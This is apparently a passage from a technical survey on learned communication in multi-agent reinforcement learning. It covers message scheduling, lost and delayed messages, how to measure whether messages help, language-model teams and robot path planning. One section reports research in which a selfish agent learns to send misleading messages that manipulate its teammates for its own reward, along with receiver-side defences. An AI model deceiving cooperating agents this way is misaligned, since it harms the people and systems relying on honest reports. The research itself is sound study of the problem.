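Two agents that transmit at the same time on a shared radio channel can interfere with each other's messages. A gate such as IC3Net's reduces the number of messages but does not prevent all agents from transmitting at once. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet, which allows only k agents to broadcast per step. Each agent computes a weight from its own observation, and the k agents with the highest weights broadcast. The agents can determine who broadcasts without a central scheduler by using a version of the method that Wi-Fi devices use to share a channel.

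Backpropagation cannot pass through the choice of speakers, so SchedNet trains a critic to estimate the return from the state and all the weights. SchedNet adjusts each agent's weights in the direction that raises this estimate. The critic also helps train the messages and actions.

In the main test, four predators searched for a moving prey and only one could speak per step. One predator saw a 5 × 5 area and the others 3 × 3. SchedNet improved on taking turns by 43%, measured by the time to catch the prey. In a sample of 25 steps under SchedNet, the predator with the wider view spoke 14 times and the others 3 or 4 times each. Taking turns did about as well as agents that never communicated, and choosing speakers at random in proportion to their exponentiated weights did barely better. A team in which everyone could speak at every step did best.

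In a second task, two agents both had to reach their destinations, but each could see only the other's situation. SchedNet beat turn-taking by 32%. The agent whose partner had further to go spoke 18 times in 25 steps.

### Lost messages

Digital radios usually attach a checksum to each packet and discard packets that fail the check, so interference tends to remove messages rather than distort them. In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained StarCraft teams with perfect communication and then dropped 90% of messages, at random on each link. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games.

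| Map | All messages arrive | 90% lost, gaps ignored | 90% lost, last message reused | 90% lost, Herald | All messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| 2s3z | 80.8% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 79.3% | 50.6% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 30.1% | 2.5% |
| corridor | 57.9% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 52.5% | 6.1% |

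The last column shows how dependent these agents had become on messages. It does not show how a silent team would perform, because the agents had no chance to retrain without messages. A tenth of the messages was enough to close three quarters of the gap between full and blocked communication on 8m, but only a seventh on corridor.

When a message is lost, an agent can reuse the last one it received, and a method called TMC builds on this idea. But with 90% loss, a run of missing messages lasts ten steps on average, and old messages can be misleading. On the StarCraft map 5m_vs_6m, reusing them was worse than blocking communication altogether.

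Hu and colleagues' system, Herald, predicts each missing message. A recurrent network at the receiver tracks what teammates have sent, then estimates what they would be sending now and how reliable that estimate is. It trains first on recorded games in which every message arrived, then on games played with its own predictions. The agents' original networks stay unchanged. On average, Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate with full communication. It also worked at loss rates not used in training and when messages were lost in bursts.

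Herald's success suggests that a network that had learned how the team usually plays could predict many of the lost messages. But prediction cannot replace a message about something unforeseeable, such as an enemy that only one agent has just spotted.

### Does training with faults help?

The evidence on training agents with a faulty channel is mixed. Training with noise helped agents cope with bit errors in the number-matching task. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes Message-Dropout, which randomly removes messages during training so that agents learn to cope without them.

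Losing many messages can also make training fail. When Hu and colleagues let the agents' networks adapt for 10,000 steps alongside two earlier methods for predicting missing messages, win rates fell to 1% or less. When they trained only the predictors, one method won 41.7% of games on corridor and 75.8% on 8m. However, the adaptation phase was short, and both methods were designed for teams that train from scratch with an imperfect channel.

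Some teams can tolerate message loss that they didn't experience in training. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests with four robots in which 50% to 95% of messages were lost. The robots repeatedly plan a short sequence of moves and refine it when messages arrive. Their success rate fell gradually as more messages were lost.

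Such tests are rare among systems that use graph neural networks. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list the constraints under which researchers tested eleven methods at execution:

- GA-Comm, MAGIC, GACG and LTS-CG faced none of the four constraints in the list, which are limited range, limited bandwidth, noise and loss.
- DGN, LSC, MAGE-X and GPPO faced limited range only.
- HetGPPO faced limited range and noise, and HetNet limited range and bandwidth.
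- MAGEC, the patrol system, faced limited range, noise and loss, with at most six agents.

For DGN and LSC, the two methods tested with 60 agents, the only channel constraint was limited communication range. The list does not record whether methods were tested with delayed or hostile messages.

### Late messages

A late message can be worse than none if the receiver treats it as current. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score each late message with two comparisons:

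score = [Q(with the late message) − Q(with no message)] − λ KL(timely ‖ late)

The bracketed expression estimates how much the message helps. The KL term, weighted by λ, compares the action probabilities implied by a critic after a timely message with those after the late one. A report that a corridor is blocked may still score well after a ten-step delay, while a report of a moving target's position may not.

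They also prove an upper bound on the return that a team loses through delay. Let Δ be the KL divergence between the agent's own action probabilities with timely and with late messages, and let rewards lie between −R and R. Then

loss ≤ (2R/(1 − γ)) E[Σ γᵗ √(Δₜ/2)]

The bound is zero when lateness does not affect the agent's choices, but otherwise it is very loose. If √(Δ/2) equals x at every step, the bound is 2Rx/(1 − γ)². The returns of any two policies differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), so the bound improves on this limit only if x is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, x must be below 0.01, which means lateness changes the agent's action less than 1% of the time.

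In the system built on these scores, an agent requests a message only if it expects a positive score, and senders include predictions of what they will observe later. In tests with random delays, this system did better on average than the other communicating systems. DACOM, an earlier method, instead learns how long an agent should wait for messages before it acts. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train messages to reduce uncertainty about later states, and report that performance stays high under heavy compression.

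### One selfish agent

So far, every sender has wanted the team to succeed. Blumenkamp and Prorok, in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team with a graph neural network, then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward. The other agents' networks stayed fixed while the newcomer learned. Its weights θₙ moved in the direction

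E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) Aₙ], summed over all agents j

where the gradient is with respect to θₙ, πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability of agent j's action, and Aₙ measures how much better than expected things went for the selfish agent. Because messages connect the networks, its training signal includes the effect of its messages on everyone else's actions. Nobody told it to deceive, but it could learn to send whatever made the others behave to its advantage.

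In the two coverage tasks, six agents earn reward for visiting cells that no agent has visited. In the split version, only cells on one side of the map count. In path planning, 16 agents must reach their own goals without sharing a cell. The table gives average returns, with the selfish agent's return after the slash.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
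| Cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Selfish agent, unable to send | 58.6 / 45.5 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 28.0 / 17.8 |
| Selfish agent, able to send | 45.6 / 103.7 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 8.9 / 37.7 |
| After the others relearn | 60.8 / 32.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The ability to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. In all three, the other agents ended up worse off than a cooperative team with no channel. In coverage, the messages mostly moved reward to the selfish agent, which gained 58 points while the five other agents lost 65 in total. In path planning, the selfish agent gained 20 points while the 15 others lost about 287 in total.

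To find out what the agents were sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct each cooperative agent's observation from its message. In the coverage task, the reconstructions had a precision score of 0.82 for cooperative agents but 0.29 for the selfish one. The selfish agent's messages also gave the others a false picture of which cells the team had covered. This supports the view that it was misleading them, whereas the low score alone could just mean that it used a different code. When agents did not compete for anything, being able to send messages made no difference to performance.

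Once the other agents resumed learning, they recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent earned less than when it could not send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left for future work the case in which both sides keep adapting. The attack also needed gradients through the other agents' networks, which an outsider would not normally have.

### Defences and their assumptions

Digital signatures can stop an outsider from forging a teammate's messages, but they do not help if an attacker controls the teammate. Hu and colleagues describe two kinds of learned defence against false content. One trains policies that are guaranteed to withstand a given kind of altered message. The other includes malicious teammates as part of the problem from the start of training. Both are designed for a particular threat, so a new kind of attack may require retraining the team.

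Herald checks messages at the receiver by comparing each one with its own prediction and with the messages from other teammates. It discards those that look false and fills the gaps with predictions. Hu and colleagues tested it on corridor with 90% of honest messages lost and every false message delivered. The most damaging attack altered messages based on how the changes would affect the receiver's action, which requires knowledge of the receiver's internal state. Herald restored much of the lost performance, even when false messages were more frequent than in training. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate checker for each type of attack, so the tests do not show how Herald would handle an unfamiliar attack.

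When a weak attack changed only ten of the 33 fields in each message, the team without the check could win more often than with no attack. The other 23 fields were still true, and they arrived when most unaltered messages did not. Discarding every altered message can therefore hurt the team more than it helps.

Checks that rely on agreement work best when several agents observe the same thing and most of them are honest. But a message is most valuable when it contains something nobody else has seen, and then no teammate can confirm it. A filter strict enough to stop dishonest agents from inventing dangers may also reject the only report of a real one.

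## How to tell whether the messages help

Protecting a channel takes effort and bandwidth, so designers need to know how much the messages are worth. Most experimenters train one team with a channel and another without, and subtract the scores. The difference combines the value of communication with the flaws of both trained teams:

measured gain = value of communication + silent team's shortfall − messaging team's shortfall

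A team's shortfall is the gap between its score and the best score possible with the same channel. In the lever game, the published gain of 0.35 equals the difference between the best possible scores with and without messages (0.326), plus the shortfall of the team without messages (0.084), minus the shortfall of the team with messages (0.06). In most tasks nobody knows the best possible scores, so experimenters have to keep both shortfalls small by training both teams well.

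### What a fair comparison needs

The silent team needs memory, because an agent can sometimes work out from past observations what a teammate would otherwise have to tell it. It also needs a network of the same size, because graph layers add weights and a larger network may do better with or without messages. One way to match the two teams is to give the silent one the same graph network and remove the edges, so that each agent processes only its own vector.

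Both teams should also train for the same number of steps, with settings such as the learning rate tuned equally carefully. A short training run can favour the team that learns faster. For example, SACHI's lead over silent QMIX in the Reference task halved with longer training.

If the messaging team's critic receives all agents' observations, the silent team's critic should receive them too. Otherwise part of the measured gain comes from the critic.

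The task must also leave room for messages to help. Experimenters can estimate the most that messages could add, V\*(pooled) − V\*(silent), by training a third team whose members receive all the observations. If the silent team scores 60, the messaging team 75 and the pooled team 80, messages have closed three quarters of the gap. If the pooled team also scores 60, the task is probably unsuitable for testing communication. The estimate is rough because a long pooled observation can be hard to learn from.

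### Messages that nobody uses

A higher score doesn't show what the agents tell each other, so researchers also examine the messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour. Most of the measures the paper reviews test only signalling.

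Lowe and colleagues showed why this matters with a simple game. Two agents see two tables of random payoffs, one for each agent. They each send the other one symbol, then act at the same time. The researchers measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. They then trained other pairs with a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery. The table gives speaker consistency for three sizes of payoff table.

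| Training | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled channel | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Scrambling prevented the agents from informing each other, but their messages still matched their actions about as well as before. Their rewards also hardly changed. On the smallest tables, they were 1.42 with scrambling and 1.43 without it.

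The correlation arose because one network computed both the action and the message. Choosing good actions required the network's hidden layer to separate situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message output tended to differ between them. With separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared.

These agents had little reason to listen, since both saw both payoff tables. Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the other agent's action, and the classifiers were almost as accurate without that agent's message. In a partially observable task, the sender may know something the receiver cannot see, so listening is more worthwhile. Even in such tasks, a correlation between an agent's messages and its actions is weak evidence of communication, because many systems use shared layers for both. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*,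 a 2020 survey, mentions several studies in which agents seemed to communicate but had settled on strategies that did not use language.

### Measuring influence on the receiver

A test of listening has to relate one agent's message to another agent's action. An early measure, instantaneous coordination, is the mutual information between the two, computed from how often each message and action occur together across episodes. It can miss listening completely. In the coin game, suppose agent 1 sends the value of its coin and agent 2 answers with the exclusive-or of the two coins. Agent 2's answer always depends on the message, but it also depends on agent 2's own coin, so 0 and 1 are equally likely after either message and the measure is zero.

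Lowe and colleagues instead hold the situation fixed and change only the message. Their causal influence of communication (CIC) is the average over situations of

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m)/(p(a)p(m))], with p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) π₂(m | o₂)

Here π₂(m | o₂) is the probability that the sender sends message m after observing o₂, and π₁(a | o₁, m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after observing o₁ and receiving m. In the payoff game, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, so most messages had almost no effect on the receiver's next action.

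The result depends on how the experimenter chooses which messages to try. If the sender in the coin game always reports its coin truthfully, only one message has a positive probability in each situation, so the formula gives zero even though agent 2's action depends on the message. If the experimenter instead tries both messages with equal probability, the formula gives one bit.

Influence doesn't guarantee a benefit. The one-way message in the coin game changes agent 2's answer every time without raising the team's best score.

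*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simpler test, which trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives. Accurate predictions are consistent with the agent using the messages but don't prove it, because two predators near the same prey may move in similar ways even if neither uses the other's messages.

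### Cutting, swapping and retraining

Experimenters can also tamper with the messages and measure how much return the team loses. The quickest way is to replace every message with zeros after training, but this can exaggerate the value of the messages. Suppose a message m is always 1, and the receiver turns left when 2m − 1 is positive. Because m never changes, it carries no information, and the receiver always turns left. Setting m to 0 makes the receiver turn right, and it may crash. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those in training, even when the missing input contained no useful information.

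Replacing a message with one from another episode avoids this error, because the substitute in the example would also be 1. Swapped messages look normal but are unrelated to the current situation, so the drop in return indicates how much the team relies on their content. The drop can still be larger than the benefit of communication, because a false report may do more harm than no message and the agents have had no chance to adapt.

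To compare methods, Lowe and colleagues recommend training each one from scratch both with and without communication. Retraining and swapping work well together:

| Effect of swapping messages | Silent team trained from scratch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Return falls | Scores lower | Messages help at execution |
| Return falls | Scores as high | The team relies on messages but could have learned to do without them |
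| No change | Scores lower | The gain comes from training or a weak baseline |
| No change | Scores as high | Messages make no difference |

HIBCG on MAgent resembles the third case, since its lead over silent QMIX survived the removal of its messages.

### Influence between agents that never met

Some researchers measure influence without tampering with anything, by analysing records of what agents did. A common measure is transfer entropy:

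T(i → j) = I(agent i's past; agent j's next action | agent j's past)

Transfer entropy from agent i to agent j is positive when both agents' pasts together predict agent j's next action better than agent j's past alone. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, researchers usually shuffle agent i's record many times and compare the real value with the shuffled ones.

*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested this procedure on pairs of agents from separate training runs. The agents had never interacted, so they could not have influenced each other, and a sound test would flag about 5% of the pairs. The test flagged all of them in a social dilemma and 99.95% in a coordination game.

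The false alarms occur because agents usually explore a lot early in training and less later. Suppose each of two unconnected agents takes an unusual action half the time in the first half of training and never in the second. If agent j has just taken its usual action, the probability that it takes the unusual one next is 1/6. If agent i has also just taken its unusual action, training must still be in its first half, so the probability for agent j rises to 1/2. Agent i's past improves the prediction only because it indicates the stage of training. Shuffling the whole record destroys this information, so the real value looks exceptional compared with the shuffled ones.

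The table gives the share of unconnected pairs flagged after different corrections.

| Correction | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shifting the record in time instead of shuffling it | 100% | 98.2% |
| Leaving out the early period of changing exploration | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Conditioning on the stage of training | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffling only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

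Leaving out the early period was therefore enough in one game but not in the other, and it discarded two thirds of every run. Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, which keeps the trend across training. This correction detected 82.5% of the artificial links they added to the social dilemma's records, compared with 58% for conditioning on the stage of training. With four learners in the social dilemma, however, it still flagged 9.8% of unconnected pairs.

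Freezing the policies before recording would remove the drift caused by learning. Even then, transfer entropy would not isolate the effect of messages, since agents can also influence each other through observed actions. An experiment that changes only the message can separate its effect from that of the actions.

### Memory, credit assignment and better critics

A new communication system often differs from its baseline in several ways at once. *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (Wang, Everett and How, 2019) shows how much memory can matter. In its task, two agents must reach a goal at the same moment. Each knows its own position and the goal's, but learns the other's position only when the other sends it. The agents share a fixed message budget for each episode of about 100 steps.

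Plain MADDPG, which has no memory, failed to learn the task with 20 messages. Even with 200 messages, enough for both agents to report at every step, it did worse than the version with memory did with 20. An experimenter who gave memory only to the messaging team could easily mistake the effect of memory for the effect of communication.

Wang, Everett and How also tested memory in different parts of the system. The agents learned when only the critic had memory, but not when only the policy did. Since the critic is used only during training, much of this gain came from better training. Messages still mattered, because the full system performed worse as its communication budget shrank.

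A second source of improvement is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. Su, Adams and Beling (2020), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication*, combined messages with an earlier method called COMA. COMA's central critic compares an agent's action with the alternatives while holding its teammates' actions **a**₋ₙ fixed:

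Aₙ = Q(s, **a**) − Σ πₙ(a′ | oₙ) Q(s, (**a**₋ₙ, a′)), summed over agent n's possible actions a′

Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to brake or drive on, and the critic estimates the team's return as 10 if the vehicle brakes and 4 if it drives on. The average is 7, so braking gets +3 and driving on gets −3. The team's raw reward would also reflect what the other vehicles did.

Su and colleagues found that their combined system, CCOMA, did better than both COMA and independent Q-learning with the same communication module. The comparison with COMA is the relevant one for judging whether messages help, because both systems use the same kind of critic and credit assignment, although CCOMA's policy also has extra graph layers. The comparison with Q-learning does not isolate the value of credit assignment, because the two systems also learn in different ways.

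A graph network can also improve training without carrying any messages at execution, as in DICG and GAAC. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRA*, use a graph of which agents' behaviour affects which agents' rewards. If agent 1 affects only its own reward and agent 2's, its critic estimates

V₁ = E[Σ γᵗ(r₁ + r₂)]

and leaves out agents 3 and 4. Their rewards would add noise to agent 1's training without helping it choose between actions. One graph network in the critic combines the neighbours' rewards and another combines observations, over three layers in the main version. The policy receives only the agent's own observation.

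A variant uses observations from direct neighbours only, so it doesn't need central training. Tang and colleagues report that it still outperformed MADDPG and MAPPO, two methods whose critics use global information. The agents send no messages during execution, so communication at that stage cannot explain the improvement. A system that uses graph networks in both its critic and its policy should therefore be compared with a baseline that has the same graph critic but no communication during execution. Without that baseline, an experimenter could credit communication with gains that came from a better training signal.

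### What StarCraft and other benchmarks test

MAPPO is a common choice for the silent baseline. It adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A the critic-based estimate of how much better than expected the action was. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

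where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no further gain from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. During training, MAPPO's critic receives information from all agents, while the critics in its simpler relative IPPO each see one agent's observations. Both methods can use policies with memory. Tang and colleagues credit MAPPO with showing that PPO works across a wide variety of cooperative tasks.

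A strong baseline is of little use if the task doesn't depend on hidden information. Many communication papers use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a collection of small battles. Teams that don't communicate already win some of these battles almost every time, as teams trained with QMIX did with 25 marines.

SMAC also has a more basic problem. Ellis and colleagues showed in 2023 that agents could solve many SMAC maps by acting on the timestep and ignoring their observations, as *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) recounts. If agents can win without using their own observations, they can gain little from hearing about a teammate's.

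Ellis and colleagues therefore created SMACv2, in which one agent's observations are meant to matter for another's actions. This makes it a better test, but a good score still doesn't prove that messages helped, since HIBCG did just as well on the newer StarCraft maps without its messages.

Tessera and colleagues showed that a team can score almost as well without information as with it in a game where four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97. Agents with neither scored 9.23, because they had settled on predictable actions during training. When two of the four agents were replaced by others with fixed behaviour, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.62. The researchers then trained agents with partners who repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners, but those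 without observations did not. Random starting points therefore prevent a team from relying on a convention instead of information.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, examines how IPPO and MAPPO teams solve 37 standard scenarios without communicating. The scenarios include StarCraft-style battles, the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. It reports that policies with memory reliably beat memoryless ones in only 43% of the scenarios. Memory helped in all three of the small particle-world tasks that the group studied in detail.

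Agents may need messages even in a task that doesn't require memory. The coin game lasts one step, so memory is useless, but a two-way exchange doubles the best score. Comparing silent and pooled teams is therefore a more direct way to test whether a benchmark suits research on communication than checking whether it requires memory.

Experimenters also need to check that the baseline agents cannot communicate. In Speaker-Listener, one of the particle-world tasks, a speaker knows the goal and must use a narrow message channel to guide a listener. The task itself includes sending messages as an action, so MAPPO agents can learn to communicate even though MAPPO has no communication module.

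### Teams of language models

Researchers are now making similar comparisons for language models that learn to communicate through reinforcement learning. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a small model with a shared reward and let them exchange text. In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to list all four in order. It succeeded 93% of the time. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial published in November, uses the same task. According to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), success rose from 6.56% to 82.34% during training, and a comparison with solo agents on equal budgets was left for later instalments. A silent team could only guess the missing numbers, so this task tests whether agents can learn a protocol. Jha and colleagues' second task, finding the exit of a maze, is a harder test of what messages add, because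 one agent can succeed alone. The messaging team scored 19 percentage points higher than a team trained without messages. Its lead over four agents that had trained alone, any one of which could win for the group, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was about 7 points and significant, though the researchers trained each type of team only once. Results also vary for models without special training in communication. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that communicating teams matched four times as many independent agents on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) found that at most one of six multi-agent systems beat a single agent under matched conditions.

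## Navigation and swarms: what the messages gain

Robots that move through the same space are a natural test for learned messages, because their sensors and radios have limited range. A robot may need to know what lies around a corner, or where an approaching robot will go next. Researchers have trained such teams in two ways, and the choice affects how much they can learn by comparing a team with one that doesn't communicate.

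### Learning from an expert or from reward

In imitation learning, a central planner with access to every robot's position and goal first solves thousands of training problems. The robots' network then learns to predict the planner's moves from each robot's own observations and the messages it receives. After training, the robots act without the planner. The grid path planners and flocking controllers described below were trained this way, while InforMARL, MAGEC, GPPO and HetGPPO were trained by reinforcement learning.

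Imitation makes training easier because every move comes with a correct answer, but it can make the silent baseline too weak. In the coin game, a planner that sees both coins always names the exclusive-or. To a silent agent that sees only its own coin, the planner's answers look like fair coin flips, so the agent learns to answer at random. Two such agents score 1/4, half of what a silent team can reach. With messages, the team can copy the planner perfectly and score 1, so the measured gain is 3/4 instead of the true 1/2. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards silent agents for results, not for copying moves they lack the information to choose.

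### Path planning on a grid

In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Li, Gama and colleagues (2019) trained robots to reach separate destinations on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles in 10% of the cells. Each robot sees obstacles and other robots up to 4 cells away, and knows only the direction of its destination if that is further away. Robots within 5 cells of each other can exchange messages. They cannot see each other's destinations, so these are an obvious thing to communicate.

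The robots learned to imitate conflict-based search, a central planner that finds the best collision-free paths for the whole team. A convolutional network turns each robot's view into 128 numbers, and a graph layer then computes

X′ = σ(XA₀ + SXA₁ + S²XA₂)

Row i of the matrix X is robot i's vector. S has a 1 for each pair of robots in range and 0 elsewhere, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and A₀, A₁ and A₂ contain learned weights. The first term uses the robot's own vector. SX adds up its neighbours' vectors, and S²X adds up what those neighbours received, which takes a second round of messages. Dropping both terms with S gives a baseline without communication that has the same view and learns from the same expert, but has a third as many weights in this layer. Neither version has memory, so a robot cannot recall that it has just tried and failed to pass another.

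A safety rule makes a robot stand still if its chosen move would cause a collision. Two robots that each try to enter the other's cell can therefore block each other until time runs out. To reduce deadlocks, Li and colleagues regularly ran the partly trained team on 500 practice problems, used the planner to solve the cases where robots got stuck, and added the solutions to the training data. A test counted as a success only if every robot arrived within three times the planner's completion time.

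In tests with 4 to 12 robots, success rates fell as teams grew, and they fell much faster for robots that did not communicate. The communicating robots also generally did better than a version of ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule that needs no messages. ORCA is a useful comparison because it is not learned from the planner, so the flaw in imitation that the coin game illustrates does not apply to it.

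The same network can control teams of other sizes. The table shows how much longer the robots' paths were in total than the planner's when the robots exchanged two rounds of messages.

| Robots in training | Tested with 4 | Tested with 8 | Tested with 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 7.1% |

Networks trained with 12 robots did better than networks trained with 4, even in tests with 4 robots. Li and colleagues suggest that larger teams get in each other's way more often, which gives the network more practice at resolving conflicts, and that very small teams form unusual communication graphs. A network trained with 10 robots also worked with 60 on a 50 × 50 grid, where at least 57 of the 60 reached their goals in 97% of cases. Using two rounds of messages instead of one brought only slightly more robots to their goals.

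### MAGAT: attention and a thousand robots

The graph layer above gives every neighbour's message the same weight. MAGAT, introduced in *Message-Aware Graph Attention Networks for Large-Scale Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020), replaces the plain sum with attention. MAGAT also learned by imitating a central planner, from 21,000 cases with 10 robots on a 20 × 20 grid, and it uses one round of messages. The table gives success rates with 100 robots on a 65 × 65 grid.

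| Numbers per message | MAGAT | Same network without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 91% | 83% |
| 64 | 85% | 78% |
| 32 | 81% | 82% |
| 16 | 78% | 77% |

Attention added 8 percentage points with the longest messages and almost nothing with the two shortest. The table does not show how much the messages helped, because every team in it communicated.

It also overstates the harm from shortening messages. In these versions, the robot's own observation passes through the same compressed vector as its message, so a shorter message also leaves the robot with less detail about its own surroundings. When Li and colleagues let each robot keep its full vector alongside the combined messages, MAGAT performed about as well with 16 numbers per message as with 128.

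With 1,000 robots on a 200 × 200 grid, a version of MAGAT succeeded in more than 80% of cases, although it had trained with only 10. Its computations took about 21 minutes per case, while the central planner took more than nine hours. Both settings have one robot per 40 cells, so each robot's surroundings in the large team were much like those in training. Most versions of MAGAT also worked at higher densities, with success rates staying above 92% as the number of robots on a 50 × 50 grid rose from 10 to 60.

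*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes LaGAT, in which an improved MAGAT suggests moves to LaCAM, a search algorithm that plans for all the agents together. An added mechanism detects deadlocks. Because the learned messages guide a search through joint plans, LaGAT's results do not show how well robots would do if they relied on messages alone.

### InforMARL: fewer facts, better organised

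*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation* (Nayak, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents InforMARL, a system trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm MAPPO. In the main task, each agent moves in two dimensions and must reach its own goal without hitting obstacles or other agents. It observes its own position and velocity and where its goal is.

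An agent gets all other information through a graph whose nodes include agents, obstacles and goals. A one-way edge from an obstacle to an agent means the agent can sense the obstacle, and a two-way edge between agents is a communication channel. Both kinds of edge exist only within a sensing radius. Each agent receives its neighbours' relative positions and velocities, and their goals, and two attention layers combine this information.

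The table compares success rates over 100 test episodes. An episode succeeds if all agents reach their goals.

| System | Information about others | 3 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InforMARL | Nearby agents, obstacles and goals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MAPPO with memory | Positions of everything | 96% | 88% | 79% |
| QMIX with memory | Positions of everything | 28% | 12% | 2% |
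| DGN with ATOC's gate | Other agents only | 35% | 0% | 0% |

The MAPPO agents knew where all the others were, but they lacked two kinds of information that InforMARL's agents received, namely how fast others were moving and which goal belonged to whom. They also received the positions as one long list, which grows with the team and is harder to learn from. InforMARL's 21-point lead with ten agents therefore reflects both richer information and a better way of processing it. How much of the lead comes from communication is unknown, because Nayak and colleagues did not test a version that kept the sensing edges and removed the channels between agents.

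The closest Nayak and colleagues came to a silent baseline was a team of MAPPO agents that received a list of nearby entities' positions, with zeros for those out of range. These agents did much worse than agents that always received all positions, even when the list had room for every other agent and obstacle. Nayak and colleagues blame the entries that switch between positions and zeros as entities move in and out of range. This silent baseline therefore has an input format that is hard to learn from, which hurts its performance.

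DGN's agents could exchange messages, but none of them could sense the obstacles, so they could not warn each other about them.

InforMARL's reward improved as the sensing radius grew to 0.5 m, then changed little up to 5 m. An agent can travel about 0.2 m in one step, so distant agents have little effect on its next move. The radius sets both how far agents can see and how far they can communicate, so this test does not separate the effect of communicating farther from that of seeing farther.

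Agents trained in teams of three still succeeded in every test with 15, but collisions per agent rose from 0.40 to 1.28. Training with ten agents lowered that only to 1.20, which suggests that crowding was the main cause, not the unfamiliar team size. In three other tasks (covering goals, forming a polygon and forming a line), both InforMARL and MAPPO with all positions succeeded at least 99% of the time. InforMARL did so with seven agents after training with three, whereas MAPPO was trained separately for each team size.

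### MAGEC: patrols that lose robots and messages

Robot teams in the field also lose members. OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, fielded nearly 200 autonomous ground and air vehicles, which had serious trouble coordinating when some dropped out and communication was difficult. *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination* (Goeckner, Sui and colleagues, 2024) presents MAGEC, which was designed for such conditions.

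MAGEC's robots patrol a network of places and try to minimise the average time since each place was last visited (average idleness). They learned with MAPPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a critic that had complete information. Four robots trained on one map, and six then patrolled another in a more realistic simulator with noisy sensors. In most tests, a robot could observe places and teammates within 40 m. It also received teammates' positions, reports of places reached and notices of lost robots. Engineers chose the content of these messages, and training determined only how the robots used them.

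In one test, where the robots had unlimited sight and perfect communication, MAGEC did far better than three established patrol algorithms. That lead is weak evidence that messages help, because each robot could already see the whole map and all its teammates.

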